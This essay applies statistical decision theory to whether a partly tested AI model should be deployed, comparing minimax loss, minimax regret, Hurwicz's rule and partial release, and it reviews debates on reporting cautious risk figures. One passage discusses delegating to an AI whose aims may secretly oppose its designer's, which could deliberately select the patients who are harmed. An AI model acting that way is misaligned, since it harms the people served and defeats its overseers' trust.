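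Some of these tests may be unnecessary. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, propose checking the results as they arrive and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. When the capability really is absent, this method needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than fixing the number in advance. They also find that several widely cited evaluations were too small to support the negative findings they reported.

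Kaur assumes that tests are approximately independent, but benchmark prompts often aren't, because their writers produce many of them from a few templates. If prompts come in groups of ten and the correlation within a group is 0.1, each prompt provides about half as much information as an independent one, and 915 becomes roughly 1,740. Kaur describes this correction as a rough approximation. Kaur works at a company laboratory, APIsec Research Labs, and the paper is a preprint, but the mathematics is simple enough to check by hand.

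Even 92,097 clean tests would not narrow the assistant's identified range if they all came from familiar requests. Familiar tests are equally likely to be clean whether the assistant always fails on the neglected tenth or never does. The likelihood ratio between these two hypotheses stays at exactly 1 after any number of such tests, so an evaluator who needs it to fall to 0.01 will never reach that threshold with familiar tests alone.

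## What changes when the figure decides whether to deploy?

A company that can't test the neglected tenth of its assistant's traffic still has to release the assistant or hold it back. The right choice depends only on whether the risk is above or below the level at which harms outweigh benefits, so a reported figure can be badly wrong without doing any damage. Suppose that level is 0.05 and the company releases whenever the reported risk is lower. If it reports 0.01 when the true risk is 0.04, the error doesn't matter, because release is right in either case. Reporting 0.04 when the true risk is 0.06 is a smaller error, but it leads the company to release an assistant that does more harm than good.

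### The as-if risk of each rule

Suppose each use of the assistant brings benefits worth one-twentieth of the damage from a harmful use. The break-even risk, t, is then 0.05. If p is the deployment risk and the damage from one harmful use counts as 1, deploying has a loss of p − t per use and withholding has a loss of zero. Over a million uses, an assistant with a risk of 0.109 does net damage equal to that of 59,000 harmful uses, while one with a risk of 0.009 brings a net benefit as large as the damage from 41,000 harmful uses.

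Whatever rule the company applies to the range from L to U, it makes the same decision it would make if it knew the risk was a particular value. That value is the rule's as-if risk, and the company deploys when the as-if risk is below t.

Under minimax loss, the company looks at the largest loss from deploying, U − t, and withholds whenever it is positive. The as-if risk is therefore the upper end of the range, 0.109.

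Under minimax regret, the company compares the maximum regret of each choice. If it deploys, its regret is at most U − t = 0.059. If it withholds, its regret is at most t − L = 0.041, the net good that users would miss. It deploys if U − t is smaller than t − L, or equivalently if (L + U)/2 is below t. The as-if risk is therefore the midpoint, 0.059.

The average of p − t is the mean risk minus t, so only the mean matters under expected loss. When the evaluator was only reporting a figure, linear loss led to a median or a higher quantile. It leads to the mean here because each additional harmful use adds the same loss whatever the risk already is.

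The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed another rule in 1951. It scores each action by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes. If the worst outcome has weight h, the as-if risk is hU + (1 − h)L. The assistant's company deploys when h is below 0.41. *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (Cui, 2021) points out that minimax regret is the same as Hurwicz's rule with h = 1/2 when the choice is all or nothing.

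Some people think that wrongful deployment is worse than its harms alone suggest, perhaps because the victims never agreed to the risk. They can multiply its regret by K. The company then deploys if K(U − t) is below t − L, so the as-if risk is

(KU + L) / (K + 1).

This is also the formula for a report under linear loss with a cost ratio of K. With K = 9, it gives 0.099. A company that applies this weight to a figure the evaluator has already raised counts the caution twice. Minimax regret would favour releasing the assistant only if K were below about 0.7, meaning the company would have to consider wrongful withholding the worse mistake.

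| Rule | As-if risk | Decision at a break-even risk of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax loss | 0.109 | Withhold |
| Minimax regret | 0.059 | Withhold |
| Minimax regret, K = 9 | 0.099 | Withhold |
| Expected loss, uniform prior | 0.059 | Withhold |
| Expected loss, prior falling to zero at the top | 0.042 | Deploy |
| Same prior, K = 9 | 0.065 | Withhold |
| Expected loss, prior expecting 1% failures | 0.010 | Deploy |
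| Hurwicz, h = 0.3 | 0.039 | Deploy |

If t were outside the range, all of these rules would lead to the same decision. When t is inside it, the decision depends on the rule and, for expected loss, also on the prior.

Minimax loss is the most cautious rule in the table only if withholding is safe. Suppose users who are turned away would go to an older assistant with the same benefits and a risk between 0 and 0.115. The worst loss from releasing the new assistant is 0.109 − 0.05 = 0.059, and the worst loss from withholding it is 0.115 − 0.05 = 0.065, so minimax loss now favours release. Minimax regret favours withholding, because the new assistant's risk could be up to 0.109 higher than the old one's but at most 0.106 lower. As Cui explains, minimax loss uses the limits on each option separately, while minimax regret uses the limits on the difference between them. A regulator who adopts minimax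 loss for the sake of safety should first check what people will do if the product is withheld.

### Serving only some of the users

A company that knew the risk exactly would serve everybody if it was below 0.05 and nobody if it was above. A company that knows only a range has a reason to do something in between. Suppose it serves a share f of its users, and both harms and benefits are proportional to f. Its regret is at most f(U − t) if the risk turns out to be high and at most (1 − f)(t − L) if it turns out to be low. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

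f = (t − L) / (U − L) = 0.041 / 0.1 = 41%.

Maximum regret is then (U − t)(t − L) / (U − L), or about 0.024, compared with 0.041 for withholding the assistant and 0.059 for releasing it to everyone. Over a million potential uses, the company's maximum regret falls from the equivalent of 41,000 harmful uses to 24,000.

No single risk figure leads to this decision to serve only some users. At 0.049 the company would serve everyone, at 0.051 it would serve nobody, and at exactly 0.05 every share would be equally good. Minimax loss, expected loss and Hurwicz's rule don't lead to it either. They score a share f as f × (as-if risk − t), so the best share is 0 or 1. Minimax regret, by contrast, still favours serving about 7% of users if wrongful deployment has a weight of 9.

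*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) values data by how much it would reduce maximum regret. Knowing the assistant's risk exactly would reduce maximum regret to zero, so that knowledge is worth 0.041 per use to a company that must serve everyone or no one, but 0.024 to a company that can release the assistant partially. If a harmful use does $100 of damage, the 0.024 comes to $2.4 million over a million uses.

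A critic can object that serving 41% of users is sure to be partly wrong. If the risk is 0.109, two-fifths of users get an assistant that nobody should have released, and if it is 0.009, three-fifths go without one that would have helped them. Defenders of minimax regret accept this because they can't rule out a mistake and want to limit its size.

The assumption that harm is proportional to the number of users is more doubtful. It is reasonable for bad medical advice, which harms each person separately. But if one user could extract instructions for a weapon and publish them, serving 41% of users might cause nearly all of the harm while providing only 41% of the benefit. There would then be little case for partial release.

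Partial release can also be unfair or illegal. *Econometrics For Decision Making* notes that laws or norms of "equal treatment of equals" often prevent a planner from giving similar people different treatments.

The company can avoid that problem by choosing which requests to serve instead of which users. On the tested requests, the assistant's failure rate is 0.01, well below break-even, and the whole range comes from the untested tenth. If the company can recognise untested kinds of request and refuse them, it gains 0.9 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.036 per potential use. Its maximum regret is the benefit it would lose if the assistant would never have failed on the refused requests. That is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, about a fifth of the maximum regret from serving 41% of users at random. The difficulty is recognising untested requests. A filter can detect a rare language or a very long conversation, but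 it is unlikely to catch a kind of request that nobody thought of.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a similar choice. A designer might let an AI system decide which patients to treat but doesn't know whether the system shares their aims. The treatment helps some patients and harms others. For each group of patients, the designer knows what share would benefit, and can either ignore the AI or fix the number of patients treated and let the AI choose them. If half of a group would benefit, treating everyone or no one gains nothing on average. An AI with unrestricted information that chooses half of the patients could pick exactly those who benefit, for a gain of 0.5 per patient, or exactly those who are harmed, for a loss of 0.5.

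Fudenberg and Liang use Hurwicz's weighting of best and worst cases. A designer who gives the worst case a lot of weight relies on the AI only in groups where close to half the patients would benefit, because better targeting could help most there. As that weight falls, the designer also relies on the AI in groups where the outcome is more predictable. The designer can also limit the AI's information, and some reliance with restricted information can be better than full trust or none.

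Deciding group by group can also go wrong, as Cui shows with a constructed example. A treatment raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points in each of two equally large groups, but the person deciding sees only ranges for its effect. Minimax regret favours the treatment when applied to everyone together, but when applied to each group separately it rejects the treatment for one of them, because the midpoint of that group's range is below zero. A company that divides its traffic into many small categories could make the same mistake and withhold the assistant where it would have helped.

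### How an option nobody chooses can change the decision

Minimax regret has an odd property that appears only when there are more than two options. Suppose the company can deploy the assistant fully or restrict it, with the following losses.

| Option | Loss at low risk | Loss at high risk | Largest regret, first two options only | Largest regret, all three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | 0 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
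| Restricted deployment | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Withdrawal | 12 | 2 | – | 12 |

With two options, the best loss is 0 at low risk and 4 at high risk. Full deployment has a regret of 6 at high risk, and restricted deployment has a regret of 7 at low risk. The company deploys fully because that option has the smaller maximum regret.

Now suppose the company could also withdraw the product. Withdrawal has the highest maximum regret, 12, so the company won't choose it. But withdrawal would have been best at high risk, with a loss of only 2, so adding it raises the regret of full deployment there from 6 to 8. Restricted deployment still has a maximum regret of 7, so the company switches to it. Adding withdrawal doesn't change the choice under the other rules. Minimax loss still favours restricted deployment, and a company that thinks low and high risk equally probable still prefers full deployment.

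Critics consider this a serious defect. A member of the company's safety committee who wanted restricted deployment could get it by proposing withdrawal, an option the member knew nobody would choose. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) treats the property as violating a very basic requirement of a good decision rule.

The same paper also gives the best answer to the objection, which comes from the economist Jörg Stoye. Under minimax regret, if in every scenario some existing option is at least as good as a new one, adding the new option can't change the decision unless it is itself chosen. Withdrawal changed the decision only because, at high risk, it was better than both alternatives. The committee member therefore can't use an arbitrary decoy and needs an option that would be best in some scenario. Someone who cares about missed opportunities should want to know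 that such an option exists. The practical remedy is to agree on the list of options before anyone calculates regret, although the argument then shifts to what belongs on the list.

### Milnor's axioms

In 1951, the mathematician John Milnor compared the classical rules for decisions under complete ignorance by listing properties, or axioms, that a good rule should have. The rules share most of these properties, such as never choosing a dominated option, but they differ on four, and no rule has them all.

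| Property | Equal probabilities | Minimax loss | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new option doesn't change the order of the others | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Listing the same scenario twice changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A cost that is unavoidable in one scenario changes nothing | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

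Giving every scenario equal probability fails the second test. If the assistant's risk is either 0.009 or 0.109, the mean is 0.059 and the company withholds it. If an evaluator then splits the low-risk scenario into one where most users write in English and another where most write in French, the mean of the three equally probable scenarios is 0.042 and the company deploys the assistant, even though nobody has learned anything about the risk.

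People who use priors can reply that this problem arises only with equal probabilities. Someone with a considered belief would divide the probability of the low-risk scenario between its two versions, and the mean would stay at 0.059. They can also cite Savage, who proved in 1954 that anyone who follows a set of plausible axioms must act as if they were maximising expected utility, which is the same as minimising expected loss. However, the company would need a prior it can defend.

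Minimax loss fails the third test. Suppose that in the example above, the company will face a lawsuit costing 10 if risk is low, whichever option it chooses. The losses at low and high risk become 10 and 10 for full deployment, and 17 and 4 for restricted deployment. The lawsuit raises the largest loss from restricted deployment from 7 to 17 and leaves the largest loss from full deployment at 10, so minimax loss switches from restricted to full deployment. The lawsuit is unavoidable, so it seems it shouldn't affect the choice. Hurwicz's rule with a weight of 0.8 on the worst case switches in the same way.

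A defender of minimax loss can say that the switch makes sense if the aim is to protect people from the worst outcome. Because of the lawsuit, people are now worst off when the risk is low, so further losses would hurt most in that scenario. This argument is convincing when the loss measures what someone finally suffers, but less so when the loss is one item among many in a large company's accounts.

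Hurwicz's rule also fails the fourth test. Suppose one action has losses of 0, 10 and 10 across three scenarios, and another has losses of 10, 0 and 10. Both have a best outcome of 0 and a worst outcome of 10. Doing half of each gives losses of 5, 5 and 10. The worst outcome is the same but the best is poorer, so the rule ranks the mixture below both actions. It thus discourages hedging that many people would see nothing wrong with.

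Hurwicz's defenders can also cite a theorem. He and the economist Kenneth Arrow listed four properties that a choice under complete ignorance should have, and showed that only rules based on each option's best and worst outcomes can satisfy all four. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) describes this as a strong argument for Hurwicz's rule, because minimax regret and equal probabilities each violate one of the properties. But evaluators are rarely completely ignorant. Someone who thinks the assistant is less likely to fail on every untested request than on some of them has a belief that the theorem doesn't take into account. The theorem also doesn't determine the weight h. The decision about the assistant depends on whether h is above or below 0.41, and no test result bears on that.

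Similarly, Stoye derives minimax regret from a set of axioms. According to *Maximin Safety* (2015), these include a preference for hedging and a symmetry condition, under which no scenario counts as more or less likely than another. They replace Milnor's first property with a weaker one, under which adding or removing options that are never strictly best doesn't affect the ranking. Each of these rules therefore follows from some list of reasonable-sounding requirements, and choosing a rule means deciding which requirement to give up. Cui concludes that no decision rule is universally optimal when the evidence leaves a range.

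### Choosing a procedure before the results arrive

Regulators usually want a procedure they can fix in advance and apply to any test results. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, examine such procedures for choosing between a new policy and the existing one when the evidence is normally distributed and cannot fully determine which is better. They find problems with all three standard ways of comparing procedures.

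Minimax loss leads to a procedure that ignores the data, as Savage had complained. Never deploying has a loss of zero whatever the true risk is, while any procedure that sometimes deploys has an expected loss above zero for some true risk above 0.05. By this standard, the company does best if it withholds every assistant, even one that passes a million tests. Defenders of minimax can avoid this by using the data to find the range before applying the worst case, as in the calculation that gave 0.109. The company then releases any assistant whose range has an upper end below 0.05, but it is no longer protected against sampling error in that upper end.

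Ruling out dominated procedures doesn't help either. When tests can reveal the answer, a classic result from 1956 shows that every procedure is dominated unless it deploys only when the results are better than some cut-off. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that no procedure is dominated when the evidence leaves a range on both sides of break-even. For example, a company might release assistants that fail 3% of their tests and withhold those that fail 1%. With a tenth of the traffic untested, the ranges are 0.027 to 0.127 and 0.009 to 0.109, and both include the break-even rate of 0.05. The first assistant might never fail on untested requests and the second might always fail on them, so this company would sometimes do better than one that released only the assistants with fewer test failures. The proof also works for many distributions other than the normal, but it doesn't apply if the evaluator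 can defend an assumption that narrows the ranges enough to exclude break-even.

Minimax regret does respond to the data, but it can have infinitely many solutions. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2023) gives one for a large class of problems. That solution is all-or-nothing when the range is narrow compared with the sampling error, and otherwise it is a share between 0 and 1. In Montiel Olea and colleagues' main example, it switches from all-or-nothing to partial when half the width of the range exceeds about 1.25 standard errors. Half the width of the assistant's range is about 55 standard errors, so partial release is the relevant case.

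Montiel Olea and colleagues found a second solution with the same maximum regret, and any weighted average of the two is a solution as well. Their formulas can be applied to the assistant by treating its estimated failure rate as normally distributed:

| Break-even risk | Share served, new solution | Share served, earlier solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 41% | 41% |
| 0.10 | 91% | 85% |
| 0.12 | 100% | 94% |

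In the last row, a company using the earlier solution would turn away 6% of its users even though the entire range is below break-even. This doesn't raise its maximum regret, because the worst case for both procedures is an assistant whose midpoint is exactly at break-even. Elsewhere, a procedure can make avoidable mistakes as long as its regret stays below that maximum.

Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the new solution because it leads to partial release less often than any other solution in a broad class. A company following it serves everyone when the estimated range is below break-even and nobody when it is above. The company can also state how much uncertainty it can accept and still release to everyone. For the assistant, the limit is the one found earlier, a failure rate on untested cases 41 times the rate on tested ones.

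*Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2023) instead squares the regret before averaging it over possible test results. This penalises procedures that usually do well but occasionally go badly wrong because of an unlucky sample. The best share is then strictly between 0 and 1, however precise the data are, and it moves closer to one half as the range widens. This rule would be of little use to a company that finds permanent partial release impractical.

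The shares depend on the assumptions behind the range, but a decision can stay the same even when those assumptions are uncertain. Yata applied his method to a school-building programme in Burkina Faso, asking whether to extend the programme to the highest-ranked fifth of the villages that had not qualified. He found that the extension would not be cost-effective under any plausible limit on how quickly the programme's effect changes from one village to another.

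### Why an estimated figure can be a poor basis for a decision

*Econometrics For Decision Making* uses the term "as-if optimization" for the common practice of doing what would be best if an estimate were accurate. A company that treats the assistant's 1% failure rate as its deployment risk would release the assistant to everyone. The maximum regret of that choice is 0.059, more than twice that of serving 41% of users.

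The same paper gives an example from Utah's juvenile courts. Judges sentenced 11% of young offenders to confinement, and 23% of those did not reoffend within two years. Among the 89% who were not confined, 41% did not reoffend. Judges don't assign sentences at random, and nobody knows how the offenders would have behaved under the other sentence. Anyone who treats the observed rates as the true effects would choose never to confine. If the unknown rates could be anything, however, confining everyone has a maximum regret of 0.45 and confining no one has a maximum regret of 0.55, so minimax regret favours confinement.

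This case shows a weakness of minimax regret as well as of as-if optimization. Minimax regret in effect counts each unknown outcome as half a success. The known success rates were below one half, so the sentence that judges had rarely used looked better only because less was known about it. Few people would accept that as a reason to confine every young offender. For the assistant, the same treatment of unknowns favours caution.

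Even a company that applies minimax regret to the whole range can go wrong if it treats the estimated ends as exact. The problem arises when several studies limit the same quantity. Manski gives the example of three doctors whose records put their patients' chance of survival at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If the patients are similar, the true chance must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5, the largest lower limit, and 0.6, the smallest upper limit. When these limits are estimates, sampling error affects the ends of the combined range unevenly.

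Suppose two independent evaluations each estimate the upper limit of an assistant's risk at 0.0925, with a standard error of 0.005, and the lower limit is known to be 0.009. A company that takes the estimates at face value calculates a midpoint of 0.0508 and withholds the assistant. But the two true upper limits probably differ, and only the smaller one counts. The smaller one averages about 0.0897 over the values the limits could plausibly have, so the average midpoint is 0.0493 and the company should deploy.

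Christensen and colleagues prove that averaging in this way is at least as good as plugging in the estimates, and strictly better where the two lead to different decisions in large samples. They apply it to 14 randomised trials of job-training programmes from several countries, to decide whether to offer training to unemployed young people in Germany in 2010. For young men, a trial in the United States and one in Brazil gave almost the same lower limit on the effect (−0.319 and −0.330), and the average standard error was 0.034. The decision was to reject the programme when they plugged in the estimates, but to adopt it when they averaged. For young women, the trials that set the limits were further apart, and both methods led to adoption.

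The result for young men depends on a strong assumption about how much the programme's effect can differ between countries. Christensen and colleagues had to make the permitted difference ten times as large as in an earlier analysis, because otherwise the trials' ranges did not overlap. In their proof, they also judge a method by its average performance over true values close to the estimates. A company that wanted protection against the worst of those values might choose a different method.

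Christensen and colleagues recommend their method for realistic cases in which an exact minimax calculation is too hard. The averaging makes no difference in the running example. Both ends of the assistant's range move up or down together, so the average midpoint equals the estimated midpoint, 0.059.

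## Should an evaluator hand over one figure, a cautious figure or the whole range?

The evaluator might give the company deciding whether to release the assistant only the figure 0.099, which is the minimax regret estimate when underestimating risk is nine times as bad as overestimating it. From that figure alone, the company can't tell whether the evaluator measured a risk of 0.099 or found a wide range and added caution, and the right decision may depend on which it was. The evaluator could instead report a figure with no added caution, such as 0.059, or report the range of 0.009 to 0.109 and let the company choose. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether experts should choose the figure, and environmental agencies have used cautious figures for decades.

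### Who should weigh the errors

Philosophers of science use the term inductive risk for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid weighing this risk, and so make value judgements as part of their work as scientists. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. An evaluator who writes 0.01 in a summary makes the same kind of judgement, by assuming that the untested requests are no worse than the tested ones. Whether the evidence for that assumption is good enough depends on who gets hurt if it is false.

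Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. He pointed out that one finding can serve many decisions. The same batch of vaccine might be meant for children or for animals, and no single standard of proof suits both. The assistant might also be used in a hospital or on a quiz site. If the evaluator reports only 0.099, the quiz site has to accept a cost ratio chosen for hospitals.

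Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who states a probability accepts the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey's supporters answer that holding a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. Heather Douglas's more practical objection is that judgement comes in earlier, when researchers classify their raw observations. In her main example, pathologists disagreed about which rat liver slides from a dioxin study showed tumours.

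Suppose the assistant's evaluator counted 100 failures in 10,000 tests, and a more lenient evaluator would have passed 40 of them as borderline. The lenient count would give a range of 0.0054 to 0.1054 instead of 0.009 to 0.109. Each end moves by less than 0.004, while the choice of a figure within the range can change the reported risk by as much as 0.1. An evaluator who reports the range therefore still makes some value judgements, but leaves the one with the largest effect to whoever uses the report.

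Jeffrey's proposal has a more serious problem here, because it requires probabilities that the tests don't provide. Three priors that fit the assistant's results equally well have means of 0.059, 0.042 and 0.010. If the evaluator reports one of these as the expected risk, it will look like a finding to the company, though it reflects a belief about untested requests.

Manski proposes reporting the whole range. In his view, Rudner and later writers on inductive risk wrongly assumed that a scientist must either accept or reject each hypothesis. When several hypotheses fit the evidence, a decision-maker can keep them all and choose an action with a rule such as minimax regret. Researchers then list the possibilities and leave the value judgments to society. Manski argues that people who disagree about much else can often agree on conclusions that rest on weak assumptions, and that scientists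 should admit what they don't know if they want the public to trust their findings.

Manski blames the preference for single figures partly on incentives. Scientists reward each other for strong new findings, and an impatient public rewards simple analyses that lead to clear recommendations. Some researchers also justify picking one hypothesis by its simplicity, but Manski knows of no serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. The simplest hypothesis about the assistant is that it fails equally often on every kind of request, which gives a figure of 0.01.

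Climate science provides a close parallel. Several dozen groups run their own climate models, and nobody has found a reliable way to say which is best. Researchers still usually combine the models into a single projection, partly because they think policymakers need one and partly because the average has matched the past climate better than the typical model has. Manski replies that this better match may be a result of algebra. Suppose two evaluators put the assistant's risk at 0.01 and 0.09. Their average is 0.05, and its squared error is 0.0016 less than the average of their squared errors, whatever the true risk is and even if both evaluators guessed.

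The division of labour that Manski recommends is not complete, because somebody still has to decide which possibilities to include. If the break-even risk were 0.02, an evaluator who assumed that untested requests fail at no more than five times the tested rate would report a range of 0.009 to 0.014, which settles the decision because all of it is below 0.02. An evaluator who allowed up to 20 times the tested rate would report a range of 0.009 to 0.029, which leaves the decision open. Readers can also misuse a range by accurately quoting only one end of it. The company can advertise a risk "as low as 0.009" while its critics warn of 0.109.

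### What an average leaves out

Some economists would give decision-makers only the mean risk. In *Behavioral Public Choice*, Viscusi and Gayer (2015) compare two cars. One has a known defect risk of 2 in 1,000. The other is newer, and its risk is equally likely to be 1 or 3 in 1,000. The mean risk is the same for both, so they think a buyer should treat the cars alike, and they call the common preference for the first car irrational. This agrees with the result that a company minimising expected loss needs only the mean to decide on release. But the example specifies how likely each risk is, and an evaluator would usually have to invent those probabilities.

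A company with a credible mean can still need the range if it will learn something after release. Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019), in *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, show this with a two-round game. One option has a known 50% chance of success in each round. The other has a fixed but unknown success rate, with every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, so its average is also 50%. After a success with the uncertain option, its chance of succeeding again rises to two-thirds. After a failure, its chance falls to one-third, so the player switches to the known option. Starting with the uncertain option gives about 1.08 successes on average, compared with 1 for the known option. The uncertain option is still better if a first failure ends the game, averaging about 0.83 successes compared with 0.75 for the known option.

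A company that could release the assistant to a few users and withdraw it if it did badly would want to know whether a reported risk of 0.05 was a measured rate or the middle of a wide range. Knowing this is much less useful if the company wouldn't notice failures because people act on harmful answers without telling anybody.

### How people read conflicting estimates

The case for reporting a range assumes that readers can use one. *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1991) tested this with 646 adults recruited at a shopping centre in Greensboro, North Carolina. A computer asked each person to imagine moving to one of two areas. In Area A, two studies had given different estimates of the risk of a nerve disease from pollution, while in Area B the risk was known exactly. The program changed the risk in Area B until the person found the two areas equally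 bad. The risk in Area B at that point was the single figure that the person treated as equivalent to the two estimates.

When the studies found 150 and 200 cases per million, the mean answer was 178, slightly above the midpoint of 175. When they found 110 and 240, which have the same midpoint, the mean rose to 191. The increase came largely from 13 of the 58 people, who answered 240 and apparently disregarded the lower study.

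The order of the studies mattered more than the disagreement between them. The researchers reversed the order for some people and told others that the second study was more recent.

| Estimates, in the order shown | Second study described as later | People | Mean answer | Answered 240 | Answered 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, then 240 | No | 58 | 191 | 13 | 0 |
| 240, then 110 | No | 29 | 170 | 1 | 4 |
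| 110, then 240 | Yes | 94 | 197 | 23 | 0 |
| 240, then 110 | Yes | 74 | 159 | 0 | 18 |

Averaging over the two orders gives 181 cases per million without dates and 178 with them. Disagreement between the studies therefore raised the answer by only 3 to 6 cases per million, while reversing the order changed it by 21 without dates and 38 with them. Giving more weight to a later study can be sensible, since its methods may be better. This is harder to justify without dates, because the survey stated that the order meant nothing.

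The people who were given dates answered, on average, 67% of the way up the range when the high estimate came last and 38% when the low one did. If readers of an AI evaluation did the same, their mean estimates of the assistant's risk would be 0.076 and 0.047. At a break-even risk of 0.05, the average reader would oppose release in the first case and favour it in the second.

These results call for some caution because the choices were hypothetical, only 29 people saw the wide pair in reverse order without dates, and the researchers left out 56 people whose answers were incomplete or inconsistent. People also saw two separate estimates, which is not quite the same as seeing a single range. The median answer was between 175 and 185 in all four groups, so the typical person came close to averaging the two studies. Viscusi and colleagues worry more about the people at the extremes, who may strongly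 influence how society reacts.

Adding an average to the range may not solve the problem, because the high estimate can still influence people who know the average. In another part of the experiment, everybody learned that the average estimate for a fatal lymph cancer was 130 cases per million. Some people heard that the studies' estimates ranged from 105 to 135, and their mean answer was 130. Others heard 125 to 155, and their mean answer was significantly higher, even though the stated average and the width of the range were the same.

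Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1999), in *Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence*, used a similar survey to test whether the source of an estimate matters. The two estimates of cancer risk from air pollution came from government scientists, from scientists in the polluting industry, or from one of each. They explain that a reader has good reason to discount an industry's low estimate of its own pollution. But people gave extra weight to the higher estimate whoever had produced it, especially when the experts disagreed, though smokers did this less than others.

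Later work suggests that people also react strongly when they don't know whether they face a risk. In surveys that Viscusi and colleagues published in 2019, people said what their household would pay each year to remove a contaminant from drinking water. For the weedkiller atrazine, the average was $229 among those who believed it put them at risk, $168 among those who were unsure and $83 among those who believed it did not. For a chemical in plastic bottles, the averages were $205, $174 and $60. In both cases the unsure group was closer to the worried group than to the unworried one. People sorted themselves into these groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways. *Updating subjective risks in the presence of conflicting information*, a study of beliefs about climate change, reports in its abstract that ambiguity can affect different people differently, so the same pattern may not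 hold for everyone.

Even professional readers may avoid uncertain risks. Viscusi and Gayer describe an experiment in which most judges advised a drug company to sell a drug with a known risk rather than a new one whose risk was uncertain but lower. If a harm is frightening enough, readers may barely respond to its probability. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, cite a study in which people would typically pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance, but $7 and $10 to avoid the same chances of a painful electric shock. When an evaluation covers help with building weapons, readers may react in much the same way to 0.009 and 0.109.

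None of these studies shows that a single figure works better. People who receive one figure can't misread a range, but they also can't tell that the evidence is weak. They may stop believing the evaluator if later tests show that the figure was wrong, a danger Viscusi and colleagues noted in 1991.

### What happened when cautious figures became routine

An agency can avoid the problems of ranges by always reporting a deliberately high figure. US regulators have done this for decades, mostly with chemicals that might cause cancer. Nichols and Zeckhauser wrote in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986) that if one set of assumptions gave a risk of 1 in 100,000 and another gave 1 in 10,000, most agencies would use the second even if it was much less likely to be accurate.

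Under linear loss, if the higher estimate had a 5% chance of being right, an agency could justify choosing it only by treating underestimation as more than 19 times as bad as overestimation. An agency might well take that view, but it would be making the judgement inside a scientific estimate, where few readers would look for it. An article from the Cato Institute, which generally favours less regulation, criticised federal risk assessments for mixing policy judgements with science in this way. It added that the true risk is just as likely to be as low as the lower bound, which may be zero, as it is to be as high as the upper bound.

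The best-documented case is Superfund, the Environmental Protection Agency's programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. To estimate the cancer risk at a site, the agency multiplies the concentration of a chemical by how often people are exposed to it, how much they take in, and how strongly the dose affects the risk. According to Viscusi and Gayer, it uses a high value for each. An earlier study by James Hamilton and Viscusi compared the agency's estimates with the whole distribution of possible risks at a large sample of sites. For more than two-thirds of the exposure routes through soil and groundwater, the agency's estimate was above the 99th percentile of that distribution, even without counting any exaggeration in the effect of the dose.

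These high estimates didn't ensure that the money went where it would prevent the most cancer. Across 99 sites, Viscusi and his co-authors put the typical cost of preventing one case at $10.9 billion, roughly 1,000 times the value economists place on preventing one. They used the agency's high estimates of risk, so the cost would be even higher if the true risks were lower. Viscusi and Gayer also object that the agency counts people who might one day live near a site as much as people who live there now.

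Cautious figures can also put risks in the wrong order, because they rise with ignorance as well as with danger. Suppose a hospital is choosing between the assistant and a rival, and an evaluator has tested all of the rival's traffic and found a risk of 0.07. At a cost ratio of 9, the cautious figures are 0.099 for the assistant and 0.07 for the rival, so the hospital picks the rival. Under a uniform prior, however, the assistant's mean risk is 0.059, so the hospital would expect it to do less harm. One could defend the cautious ranking as a way to encourage developers to test more, but the hospital should still know that it is choosing the better-tested product, which isn't necessarily the safer one.

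Some regulators dispute the claim that they exaggerate risk. Staff of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration replied to Nichols and Zeckhauser in a letter, *Risk Assessment at OSHA*, saying that their agency relied on best estimates, not upper bounds. The agency's director of health standards later argued in Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?* that Congress might be wrong to consider risk experts overcautious. A high exposure figure can also describe real people, such as someone who drinks from a contaminated well every day for decades. That person faces more than the average risk, and an agency may reasonably want to protect them.

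Resources' *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?* reported that every re-evaluation the Environmental Protection Agency had proposed by then lowered the estimated risk, generally by about a factor of 10. The chemicals included arsenic, dioxin and a solvent used to decaffeinate coffee. This suggests that the older figures for these chemicals were too high, but the agency's other figures may not have been as far off, since it may have re-evaluated the most doubtful ones first. In September 1988 the agency decided to rewrite its guidelines.

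In 1994 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the Environmental Protection Agency's methods for assessing risk. Its committee accepted that the agency needs default assumptions where the science is incomplete, but wanted it to describe the uncertainty instead of giving only a single number. The members disagreed about how cautious the defaults should be, and the review included two opposing statements.

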